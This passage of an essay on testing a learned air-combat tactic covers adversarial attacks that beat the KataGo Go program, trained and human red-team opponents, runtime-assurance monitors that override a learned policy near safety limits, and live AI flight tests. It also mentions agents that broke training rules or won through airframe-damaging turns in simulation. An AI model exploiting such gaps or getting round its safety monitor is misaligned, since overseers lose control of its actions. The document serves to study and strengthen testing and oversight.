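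The break-even share is only as reliable as the figures behind it. If better attackers could reduce the pass's success rate to 35%, the break-even share would rise to 67%. But if every enemy has already prepared for the baseline, which is likely for a tactic in long use, the baseline succeeds only 55% of the time and the break-even share falls to 50%.

The pass may be worth keeping even after opponents know about it. Suppose an opponent can prepare for either the pass or the baseline, but not both, and preparing for one does not help against the other. An aircraft that always flies the baseline succeeds 55% of the time against an opponent prepared for it. If the aircraft flies the pass in one engagement out of seven, it succeeds about 57% of the time whichever tactic the opponent has prepared for. The choice has to be random, because an opponent could learn a schedule that used the pass in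 every seventh engagement. The gain is only two percentage points, and it disappears if opponents can prepare for both tactics at once.

### How trained opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The best-known evidence on this problem comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program on games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but could not see the network's parameters.

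The first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and attacked again. Their next attacker tricked KataGo into losing a large, ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

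Both attackers beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but both lost to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle. KataGo was far better than any human and the cycle still existed, although Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cycles should fade as players of real games become more skilled.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding hand-written examples of the ring attack to its training. The researchers made the other two, one by running nine rounds of attack and repair, and the other by building a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three, as the table shows. The "search" column gives the number of positions the defender examined before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman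 from about 64 positions.

| Defence | New attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hand-written examples, December 2023** | Gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **Hand-written examples, December 2023** | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Hand-written examples, May 2024** | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of repair** | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
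| **Nine rounds of repair** | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| **Vision transformer** | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker, whose win rate in the table is 81%, won 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Each repaired program also reliably beat the attacker it had trained against, as long as it searched a little.

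The repairs didn't carry over to slightly different attacks. Most of the new attackers still used a ring of stones, with variations that barely matter to a human player. The weakness remained when the network was changed, so Tseng and colleagues suspect it comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that play as it does. A team that repairs the offset pass should therefore expect the old opponents to lose, and give much more weight to results against new ones.

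Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the program, so a test team that splits its budget evenly between the two may stop searching too soon. The team should also report how much effort its attackers used, because "No opponent got it below 40%" is a weak claim if the attackers trained for a day and a much stronger one if they trained for a month.

An attack like the one on KataGo is harder in war, because an enemy would rarely have a copy of the policy to practise against unless it captured an aircraft or broke into the developer's network. But the ring attack also worked on other Go programs without retraining, and human experts learned to play it by hand. Secrecy delays an enemy from exploiting such a weakness, but doesn't remove it.

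### Results from 2025 and 2026

The peer-reviewed version of the defence study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), also concluded that none of the defences withstood attackers that could adapt. More recent work has made policies harder to exploit but has not shown that any of them is safe from a newly trained opponent.

The most promising methods train a policy against a growing population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), developers repeatedly train a new best response to a mixture of the other side's existing policies. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that PSRO and training against a league of opponents can reduce exploitability. Jiang also used PSRO, but within a limited training budget the full system almost never completed its mission and showed no clear gain in robustness. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results for language models. Models trained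 against attackers that kept learning resisted held-out attacks better than models trained against frozen attackers.

An agent trained by plain self-play has also done well against people who had time to adapt. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, entered the agent in the public rankings of an online strategy game with hidden information. The same frozen version ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever.

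That is good evidence that strong human players did not find a reliable counter in about two months. It is weaker evidence that a trained attacker would fail to find one, because it can play far more games than a person and try moves that look absurd. KataGo was also beating the best humans when Wang and colleagues found its weakness.

### Red teams, learned opponents and threat models

A human red team plays the enemy and tries to make a plan or system fail. An intelligence-based threat model uses what analysts know about a particular enemy to describe its equipment and methods. Learned opponents come from training, as in the Go studies. Testing against each tends to reveal different weaknesses.

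| Source of opponents | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Human red team** | Deception, refusal to fight on the expected terms, and ways to turn the aircraft's own limits against it | Weaknesses that need thousands of attempts or perfect timing, and anything the exercise rules forbid |
| **Learned opponent** | Narrow weaknesses that it can exploit repeatedly, including some that no expert would look for | Anything that the simulator or the opponent's reward leaves out |
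| **Threat model** | How a known enemy's sensors, weapons and training would cope with the tactic | New equipment, new methods and responses the enemy has not yet shown |

A red team also needs permission to win. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a US exercise that cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. The red commander, Paul Van Riper, used unconventional tactics to win major victories in the opening hours. The organisers then reset the exercise and restricted his force so that the blue side would succeed. After that, the exercise could no longer test how the blue force would cope with such an enemy.

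The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends adversarial testing with simulated enemy forces and AI, repeated as testers learn more about the system. It cautions that assumptions about adversary behavior may not match real threats. For the offset pass, the threat model can set the simulated enemy aircraft's limits, such as how hard it can turn and what its sensors can detect. Learned opponents then search for counters within those limits, and red-team pilots judge which counters a person could fly and suggest others that the simulator doesn't allow.

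### Military plans to use learned enemies

*Are You REDy?*, a 2026 article about the German armed forces' research project GhostPlay, proposes testing German and allied plans against enemy tactics learned in simulation. It criticises simulations in which analysts script the enemy, because the enemy then does roughly what the analysts expected. On GhostPlay's simulated battlefield, whenever one side finds a successful policy, the other learns to counter it.

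WILD HORNETS, a GhostPlay study with the German Army, looked at swarms of small air-launched drones attacking short-range air defences. Against a modern automated gun system, a swarm that flew low and slow succeeded in 4 out of 10 missions, which rose to 8 out of 10 when the drones learned to coordinate. Against a manually operated gun, the number of drones needed fell from about seven to four.

These results come only from simulation, and the centre that sponsors GhostPlay also funded the article. The article gives no success rate for the coordinated swarm after the defence had trained against it, which is the figure a planner would need most. The proposal is still sensible because a plan's failure against a learned enemy gives planners a specific problem to investigate, although success shows only that this enemy did not find a counter.

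Jiang's study responds to a 2026 US Air Force request for software that generates courses of action for both a friendly swarm and its adversary, with up to 200 aircraft. His code ran with 200 aircraft on one consumer graphics card, but it used made-up enemies and weapons as placeholders.

### What each live trial gives away

Live trials can reveal the tactic. A foreign ship, satellite or radio receiver might record the aircraft's path, and an analyst who saw it pass to the same side several times could start to work out a counter. Suppose, for illustration, that each flight has a 2% chance of revealing enough for the enemy to prepare. After 25 flights, the chance that the enemy is still unprepared is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. At that level the offset pass only breaks even with the baseline, so the testing would have eliminated its expected advantage.

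An opponent can learn more about a tactic from its use in combat than from its testing. *Are You REDy?* quotes a newspaper account of the 2025 missile war between Iran and Israel, in which Iran varied its missiles, launch sites and timing to find gaps in Israel's defences. Iran fired fewer missiles as the war went on, but its success rate rose. In such a war, an opponent might soon become familiar with a tactic used every day.

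The test team also has a limited supply of unprepared pilots, because anyone who has practised against the pass counts as prepared from then on. Testers should first measure the tactic's success against unprepared pilots, then let the same pilots study it and try to beat it.

All this favours simulation, because foreign observers learn nothing from even a million simulated engagements if the computers are secure. But a simulated opponent may not have the same goals as a real one. Jiang's simulated enemy gained exactly what the friendly swarm lost, which he acknowledges is a simplification. A real pilot might care more about getting home than about winning, and could respond to the offset pass by turning back before the crossing. Testers can train several opponents with different goals, including survival and delay, and use the few live flights to check the physical assumptions behind the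 counters that are most effective against the pass.

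## Testing in live systems with enforced limits

Testers can run the offset pass a million times in a simulator without risking an accident, but they also need to learn how a real aircraft flies it, and two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots could collide. Test teams reduce this danger by adding real components one step at a time and by using runtime assurance, which overrides the learned policy when the aircraft reaches a safety limit.

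### From the ground to a live opponent

In 2023 the US Air Force used a learned policy to fly the uncrewed XQ-58A. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Algorithms Fly Uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie Drone for Three Hour Sortie*, the algorithms had already been through millions of hours of simulation, flights on a crewed test aircraft, sessions on the XQ-58A's own hardware, and ground tests. Hardware sessions can reveal faults that don't appear in simulation, such as a flight computer too slow to deliver commands on time.

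The first flights can pair a real aircraft with a simulated one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical test called Have Leash, in which a wingman controlled by a neural network joins formation with a crewed leader. In the test, a real aircraft, a person in a ground simulator or a computer program could play the leader. Simulating the leader costs less than flying a second aircraft, and the wingman cannot collide with it. The plan also limited flights to daylight and clear weather, with a safety pilot on board the wingman who could take control at any time.

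An invented plan for the offset pass might have four steps.

| Step | Opponent | When the team ends a pass | When it halts the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware on the ground** | Simulated | A command reaches the controls more than 0.1 seconds late. | Engineers can't explain a late command. |
| **One aircraft in flight** | Simulated | The simulated distance falls below 500 feet. | The aircraft turns more than 5% wider than the simulator predicted. |
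| **Two aircraft, 2,000 feet apart in height** | A pilot on a planned path | Either aircraft leaves its height band. | The safety system fails to act when it should. |
| **Two aircraft at the same height** | A pilot who fights back | The distance falls below 1,500 feet. | This happens twice. |

Each step needs one rule for ending a pass and another for halting the step. Ending a pass protects the people in the air, while halting the step keeps the team from repeating a dangerous test in the hope that the problem goes away. The team should write both rules before the first flight, when nobody is under pressure to make up for delays.

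In the last step, the aircraft stay much farther apart than the 600 feet of the real offset pass. Testers would have to fly a version trained to keep a wider distance, then judge how well its results apply to the version that flies closer.

### Monitor, switching condition, backup and return of control

In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is runtime assurance with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. The same design works for either, because it uses only information about what the aircraft is doing and,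 in some versions, the next command.

For the invented aircraft, the monitor tracks both aircraft and predicts how close they will come. The backup controller flies one simple manoeuvre, a hard level turn away from the opponent. The switching condition determines when the backup takes over, and it has to do so before the aircraft breaks the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup manoeuvre would still work if it began now. In a simplified form, the backup must take over before:

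m + ½a(t − d)² < L

Here m is the distance by which the aircraft would miss each other if both flew straight on, and t is the time until they cross. The backup turn takes d seconds to begin and then accelerates the aircraft sideways at a. L is the 500-foot limit. Suppose the aircraft would miss by 300 feet, and the turn takes half a second to begin and then pulls 5 g. Adding the other 200 feet takes about 1.6 seconds of turning, so the backup has to take over at least 2.1 seconds before the crossing, when the aircraft are about 3,500 feet apart.

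The formula assumes that the opponent flies straight. If the opponent turns towards the aircraft just as hard, the backup turn gains nothing. Have Leash avoids this problem by having the leader stay close to a planned manoeuvre. This makes the monitor's prediction reliable, but the test can't show whether the offset pass works against someone who turns in early, which is how the trained opponents beat it in simulation.

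Control then has to return to the policy. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger clears, which can make control switch back and forth near a limit. A latched system keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, waits until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground. For the offset pass, a sensible condition is that the distance between the aircraft is increasing. During early tests, the supervising pilot should also have to approve the return, because the team will want to know what went wrong before the policy flies again.

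Runtime assurance can also blend commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, combines the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h is the closest the aircraft would come to its limits if it flew the backup manoeuvre from its present position. As the margin falls to zero, control shifts from the pilot (λ close to 0) to the backup (λ = 1). The constant β sets how quickly this happens.

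In September 2024 a human pilot, standing in for an AI agent, tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and the edge of the permitted area. The team completed all 14 test points in five flights. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude and area limits but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls behaved in a more complicated way than the model.

That is good evidence that the method can enforce those limits, although Singletary runs a company that develops such safety systems. The flights did not test collision avoidance, which Singletary and colleagues leave for future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined collision avoidance with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only on a simulated X-62A. The offset pass would need that combination to work in flight, beside another real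 aircraft.

### Intervening too late or too often

A monitor that acts too late lets the aircraft break the limit, while one that acts too readily interrupts safe passes and prevents the team from testing the tactic. Changing the switching point usually reduces one error but increases the other. The invented figures below are for 1,000 simulated offset passes. "Time left" means how long the aircraft could wait before the backup manoeuvre would no longer work.

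| Time left when the backup takes over | Breaches it fails to prevent | Passes it interrupts needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| **0.2 seconds** | 6 | 4 |
| **0.8 seconds** | 1 | 45 |
| **2 seconds** | 0 | 620 |

The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same choice. Their requirements, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left.

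Needless interventions also distort the results of testing a new tactic. Suppose the backup interrupts 40 of 100 live offset passes, and the aircraft wins 48 of the other 60. Its success rate in the uninterrupted passes is 80%, but the interrupted passes were probably the difficult ones. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if the aircraft would have lost all 40, to 88%, if it would have won them all, so the testers can't tell whether the pass beats the baseline's 60%.

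They can narrow this range by restarting each interrupted pass in the simulator from the moment of intervention. They should also report how often the policy and the safety system succeed together across all passes, including interrupted ones, because the armed forces would field both.

Blending can hide the same problem. With β set to 0.01 per foot, an aircraft with a margin of 100 feet gets 37% of its command from the backup. The offset pass crosses at 600 feet, 100 feet outside its limit, so at the most important moment the testers would see a mixture of the tactic and the backup manoeuvre.

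The 2024 flights showed signs of both errors. The aircraft slightly exceeded the g limit even when the commands stayed within it. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails activated well before it needed to, and the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger response near the limit would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot, or a learned policy, with less control.

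### The X-62A dogfights

The first major live programme for learned combat agents also used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat aircraft that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had included the AlphaDogfight Trials, flew dogfights against simulated opponents. The agents controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023).

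DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory as the developers whose agents flew. The agency had planned flights on a smaller aircraft first, but skipped them and saved a year or more. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not specify the differences, so outsiders can't tell whether they affected a tactic or only the way the aircraft handled.

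The X-62A's built-in protection made it easier to skip a step. Its safety trips turn off the experimental software when the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, and the aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16. These limits leave the safety pilot room to recover. Since the trips don't depend on the agent, engineers could change an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours.

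Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The flights took place in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023, with new programming almost every day. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the series can't be treated as 21 tests of one policy.

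In September 2023 the X-62A faced a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and only then flew nose to nose. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, which was probably their combined speed. They stayed more than three times as far apart as the aircraft in the offset pass but, if that reading of the speed is right, closed slightly faster. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

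Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives slightly different figures, with 21 flights before the dogfights began and speeds of Mach 2. The Air Force's figures are safer to use. The magazine adds that the team tested several starting positions, including some that put one aircraft at a disadvantage. It also reports that the earlier simulations, in which the agents consistently beat human pilots, had no rule against overloading the airframe. Some of the agents' wins may therefore have come from turns that would have damaged a real aircraft. The developers added the rule before the live flights.

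The team also tested whether the agents kept to rules of conduct. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Pentagon update that lists these as combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A weapons engagement zone is the space in which a weapon can be used against a target, and a clear avenue of fire contains only what the pilot means to hit. According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, a speaker in the programme's video said the campaign had no violations of the training rules. Falco, the agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, had routinely broken such rules in simulation.

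Hefron would not reveal who won the dogfights because the results were classified. In December 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that DARPA had briefed him on contests between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't specify whether he meant live flights. A co-founder of Shield AI claimed that its agent won 99.9% of engagements, but didn't describe the opponents or the conditions.

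The public record is therefore fairly strong evidence that a team can safely fly learned agents against a live opponent, but almost no evidence about how well they fight. It doesn't describe any new tactics or give the number of dogfights, so outsiders can't work out how low a breach rate the absence of breaches supports. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in 2024 that there was no civil or military way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

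### Flights on other aircraft

The Air Force Research Laboratory moved its agents from the X-62A to the XQ-58A, which has no pilot on board to take over. The first flight, on 25 July 2023, lasted three hours and tested what the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* calls a multi-layer safety framework. The agents performed ordinary flying and navigation tasks with the safety limits active. A second flight followed on 22 August. King's *AI-enabled air vehicle accomplishes tactical testing* reports that the agent then fought simulated opponents, using simulated weapons and mission systems. Testing the safety system before the combat behaviour was sensible, but neither account describes a new tactic or gives a success rate.

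Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing trained through self-play, controlled a Gripen E fighter during three flights in Sweden between 28 May and 3 June 2025. According to Helsing (2025), the agent manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire, while a safety pilot could take back control. Breaking Defense reports that on the third flight Centaur faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with sensor data.

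Fighting at long range is a relatively safe way to introduce a live opponent, since the aircraft need not come close. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) describes how the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off command-and-control data to see how the agent coped. These are useful robustness tests, but the companies published no results for them. Helsing claims that Centaur has "human-level capabilities" but gives no comparison, and the accounts describe no new tactic.

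In autumn 2025, Search had to override a collaborative combat aircraft when it made a wrong turn on its software's first live flight. He used a heading the team had planned beforehand, and an expert on the software was on call.

Search did by hand most of what runtime assurance does automatically. He monitored the aircraft and used the planned heading as his backup manoeuvre. But he stepped in because a turn looked wrong, and he doesn't report that the aircraft had broken any limit by then. A monitor that reacts to anything unexpected would stop every emergent tactic at the start. He was still right to step in on a first flight, when the team had little evidence about the software. The flight tested basic navigation and showed no new tactic.

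For the offset pass, the automatic monitor should react to measured distance and turn rate. The supervising pilot should still be able to stop a manoeuvre that merely looks wrong. After each stop by the pilot, the team can replay the moment in the simulator to find out whether the pilot interrupted a fault or a good tactic.

### Have Remy's unfamiliar manoeuvres

The clearest public account of unexpected behaviour in live flight comes from Have Remy, a project of the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin. It tested whether agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could evade missiles when flying a real aircraft. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes how the X-62A received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, with no real missile fired, and manoeuvred without input from its pilot.

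The participants described the tests to Aerospace America. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and the best advanced through increasingly realistic simulators. Test pilot students then sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents flew about half a dozen flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took it back when the aircraft had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded its safety limits.

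Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said the agents mostly did what the team expected, such as rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling, or weaving. At times they did things he didn't recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. First Lieutenant James Wang recalled one left turn in which the agent banked right and pushed, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. This lifted the crew out of their seats and led into a dive.

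The published evidence doesn't show whether this manoeuvre was an emergent tactic. The participants don't say whether the agent repeated it in similar situations, or whether it worked better than a standard evasion. They were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to flight, not how many missiles the agents escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. They agreed that the behaviour did carry over. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes "robust" transfer across more than 100 test points, but gives no measurements.

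The manoeuvre also shows how a safety limit can rule out a tactic. In one Guardrails test, the system kept g-forces between 0.2 and 4 to protect the pilot. The turn that Wang described required negative g, so the aircraft couldn't have made it under that limit. Developers of an uncrewed aircraft have no pilot to protect, so they could relax the limit as far as the airframe and engine allow.

The next X-62A tests replaced another simulated component. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had noted that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced that an agent had used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet and fly into position to intercept it. The X-62A completed 27 of these intercepts in eight flights. These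 tests partly address the lack of real sensors, but the company doesn't report that the T-38 tried to escape or how many attempts failed, and it doesn't claim that the agent used a new tactic.

### What 20 clean passes can show

Suppose the invented aircraft flies 20 live offset passes and never breaks its 500-foot limit. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers look for the highest rate that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time:

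p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 passes this gives about 14%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the aircraft breaks its limit in fewer than 14% of passes. Lowering this bound to the 1% set in the pass criteria takes about 300 passes without a breach. If one pass contains a breach, the testers need about 473 in total to support the same claim.

The X-62A programmes give a sense of how many flights 300 passes would take. Have Remy averaged roughly 17 test points per flight, so 300 passes at that pace would take 18 flights. At the pace of the 2026 intercepts, they would take 89. The software also has to stay the same throughout. A team that changed its software almost daily, as the X-62A dogfight programme did, would never reach 300 passes with one version.

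Twenty passes are also too few to show whether the tactic works. If the aircraft wins 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which includes the baseline's 60%.

### Combining simulation, runtime assurance and live flights

Testers can support a lower breach rate by splitting it into two parts:

breach rate = rate at which the policy needs stopping × share of those cases in which the safety system fails

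Suppose simulation shows that the policy would break the limit in at most 5% of passes if nothing stopped it, and suppose the safety system fails in at most 2% of those cases. The breach rate is then at most 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. Supporting that figure through live testing alone would take about 3,000 passes. If each of the two estimates has 95% confidence, the combined figure has at least 90% confidence.

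A team can test the safety system far more often than the tactic, because it can provoke an intervention at any time. For example, a pilot can fly toward a false altitude floor set thousands of feet above the ground, or toward a simulated opponent. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, the team needs about 149 such challenges without a failure. The 14 test points of the Guardrails flights would only show that the rate is below about 19%, if each counted as one challenge, so the case for that system also depends on its mathematics.

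Hobbs and colleagues also note that engineers don't have to verify the safety system again each time developers change the policy, so evidence about that system can build up across versions of the policy. But a new policy may need stopping more often, or may approach the limit in a way nobody has tested, so testers still have to rerun the simulations.

The 0.1% figure assumes, among other things, that the simulator gives the right rate for the policy. Live flights offer a rough check. If the 5% rate is right, 20 passes should need about one intervention. If they need five or more, the team should stop and look for an error in the simulator, because that would happen less than 1% of the time if the 5% rate were right.

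The safety system's model of the aircraft must also be accurate. Guardrails used a model that treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. If the real backup turn is slower than the modelled one, the system will switch to it too late, however well the software works.

The safety monitor must also work in situations that cause the policy to make mistakes. If both rely on the same sensor, a fault that misreports the opponent's position could send the aircraft too close and prevent the monitor from detecting it. If that happened in 1% of passes, the breach rate would be about 1%, ten times the calculated figure. The team can reduce this risk by giving the monitor a separate sensor and by feeding false positions to both systems in a ground test.

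Finally, the calculation assumes a limit on how hard the opponent can turn, which a test pilot can agree to but an enemy won't. Before anyone applies the 0.1% figure to combat, testers need to repeat the simulations and challenges with opponents that turn as hard as the enemy's aircraft can.

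## Approving the tactic, teaching it and deciding when to retest

After the live flights, someone has to decide whether squadrons may use the offset pass. The US Air Force already has a process for making this decision about tactics that pilots invent. Much of it would work for a learned tactic, but parts assume that people can read a tactic, practise it and choose to stop using it.

### How a pilot's idea becomes an approved tactic

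Air Force squadrons and groups have weapons and tactics shops, small offices that develop, teach and share tactics. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Weapons and Tactics Programs* (2023), a unit that has a graduate of the Air Force Weapons School puts that graduate in charge of its shop. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the fighter force, takes the lead in writing and issuing tactics for combat aircraft.

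Air Mobility Command (2020), which runs the transport and tanker fleets, describes its version of the process in detail. If a fighter pilot had invented the offset pass and fighter squadrons followed the same steps, it would go like this:

1. **Proposal.** The pilot writes a tactics improvement proposal. It may grow out of an after-action report, which units must submit within 45 days of an exercise or deployment.
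2. **Review board.** Squadron and group boards discuss proposals twice a year. The best go to an annual conference, which ranks them and recommends which to test.
3. **Evaluation.** The command's operations directorate approves the list of tests. A test director and a tactics expert then run each one, and may change the tactic along the way to meet the test's objectives.
4. **Manual.** Tactics staff analyse the test report and work with the Weapons School to add successful tactics to the Air Force's tactics manuals.

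Air Combat Command holds a similar conference. One year it brought about 600 people to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and produced 68 proposals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tackling the Hard Weapons and Tactics Problems*. An after-action report must contain something new to reach such a conference. At the 480 ISRW, an Air Force intelligence wing, it must describe a tactical weakness and a remedy that differs from those in the current manual or checklists.

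### When the tactic exists only inside a policy

The evaluation works almost unchanged for a learned tactic, since testers can compare the offset pass with the baseline as they would compare two human tactics. The review board also helps because experienced pilots can ask how the pass would affect their own plans. But the pass has no inventor to answer them, so the test team has to write the proposal and supply an explanation it has tested.

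It is also unclear which form the team should use. Air Mobility Command reserves tactics proposals for solutions that need no change to equipment. It counts software as part of the aircraft and requires a separate proposal to modify the aircraft. The offset pass is both a tactic and a set of numbers in the aircraft's software. A tactics board could approve the pass without the engineers knowing, and the engineers could then approve an update that changes it. The two groups would need to approve the pass together, and each would need to hear about later changes.

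During an evaluation, a tactics expert can ask a human pilot to turn two seconds later on the next run. Developers have to retrain the policy to make the same change to a learned tactic. The new version may differ in other ways, so the runs already flown provide little evidence of how it will behave.

The last step, adding the tactic to the manual, fails most clearly. A pilot who reads a new page can fly differently the next day, but the page doesn't change the aircraft's policy, and deleting it wouldn't stop the aircraft from flying the pass. The approval therefore has to name a particular software version, while crews use the manual to learn how to recognise the pass and work alongside it.

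Timing is another difficulty. A proposal that just misses the annual conference may wait a year for the next one, whereas the X-62A team reprogrammed its dogfighting agents almost daily. Once approved, though, a learned tactic can reach every aircraft overnight. A human tactic spreads more slowly, which often gives pilots time to find its faults. It would be sensible to give the offset pass to one squadron first and wait for its reports.

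### An assurance case for the offset pass

By this point the evidence for the pass comes from simulations, trained opponents, live flights and pilots' ratings. Section 5.2.7 of the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends organising such evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that a system is safe and fit for a particular purpose. The case starts with a broad claim, which is divided into smaller ones until evidence can support each. It also includes an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim, and a list of doubts, which the guidebook calls "defeaters", with an answer to each or a way of reducing the risk.

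For example, the claim might be that the aircraft rarely breaks its 500-foot limit. The evidence is 20 live passes without a breach, and the argument is that those passes resemble the ones it will fly in service. Someone could doubt the evidence because the instruments measuring distance were faulty. They could accept the evidence but doubt the argument because the live opponent turned more gently than an enemy would. Or they could challenge the claim directly with a simulation in which the aircraft breaks the limit.

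Here is a short version for the offset pass, using invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Condition on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It beats the baseline tactic.** | It succeeds in 70% of simulated engagements, against 60% for the baseline, with 356 runs of each. | Trained opponents cut its success to 40%, below the baseline's 55%. | Use it only while intelligence staff judge that more than 60% of opponents are unprepared for it. |
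| **The advantage is not a simulator artefact.** | It keeps 8 of its 10 points with realistic sensor delay and position error. | Nobody has flown it against a live opponent at its real distance of 600 feet. | One squadron uses it first and reports every result. |
| **It keeps 500 feet from other aircraft.** | Simulation and tests of the safety system support a breach rate below 0.1%. | The calculation assumes a limit on how hard the opponent can turn. | Use it only against types of aircraft within that limit. |
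| **One pilot can supervise it.** | Pilots rate the effort at 55 out of 100, against 40 for the baseline. | Friendly aircraft had to change course in 8% of engagements. | Keep friendly aircraft five miles away, with no more than three uncrewed aircraft per pilot. |

A commander could then approve the pass for one software version, against one opponent at a time, in daylight, above 5,000 feet and with a working link to the supervising pilot. The approval would include the conditions in the table. It would also require the opponent's nose to point within 20 degrees of the aircraft, because testers had found that the aircraft flies the pass only in that range and hadn't tested it outside that range. The approval doesn't change how the policy behaves, so the developers need a simple switch that runs the baseline software whenever a condition isn't met.

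The case should include the uncertainty in each figure. With 356 runs of each tactic, the 95% confidence interval for the ten-point advantage is about 3 to 17 points. If the team is 95% confident in each of the four claims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80%. According to the guidebook, overall confidence is hard to calculate, especially when some of the evidence is expert judgement.

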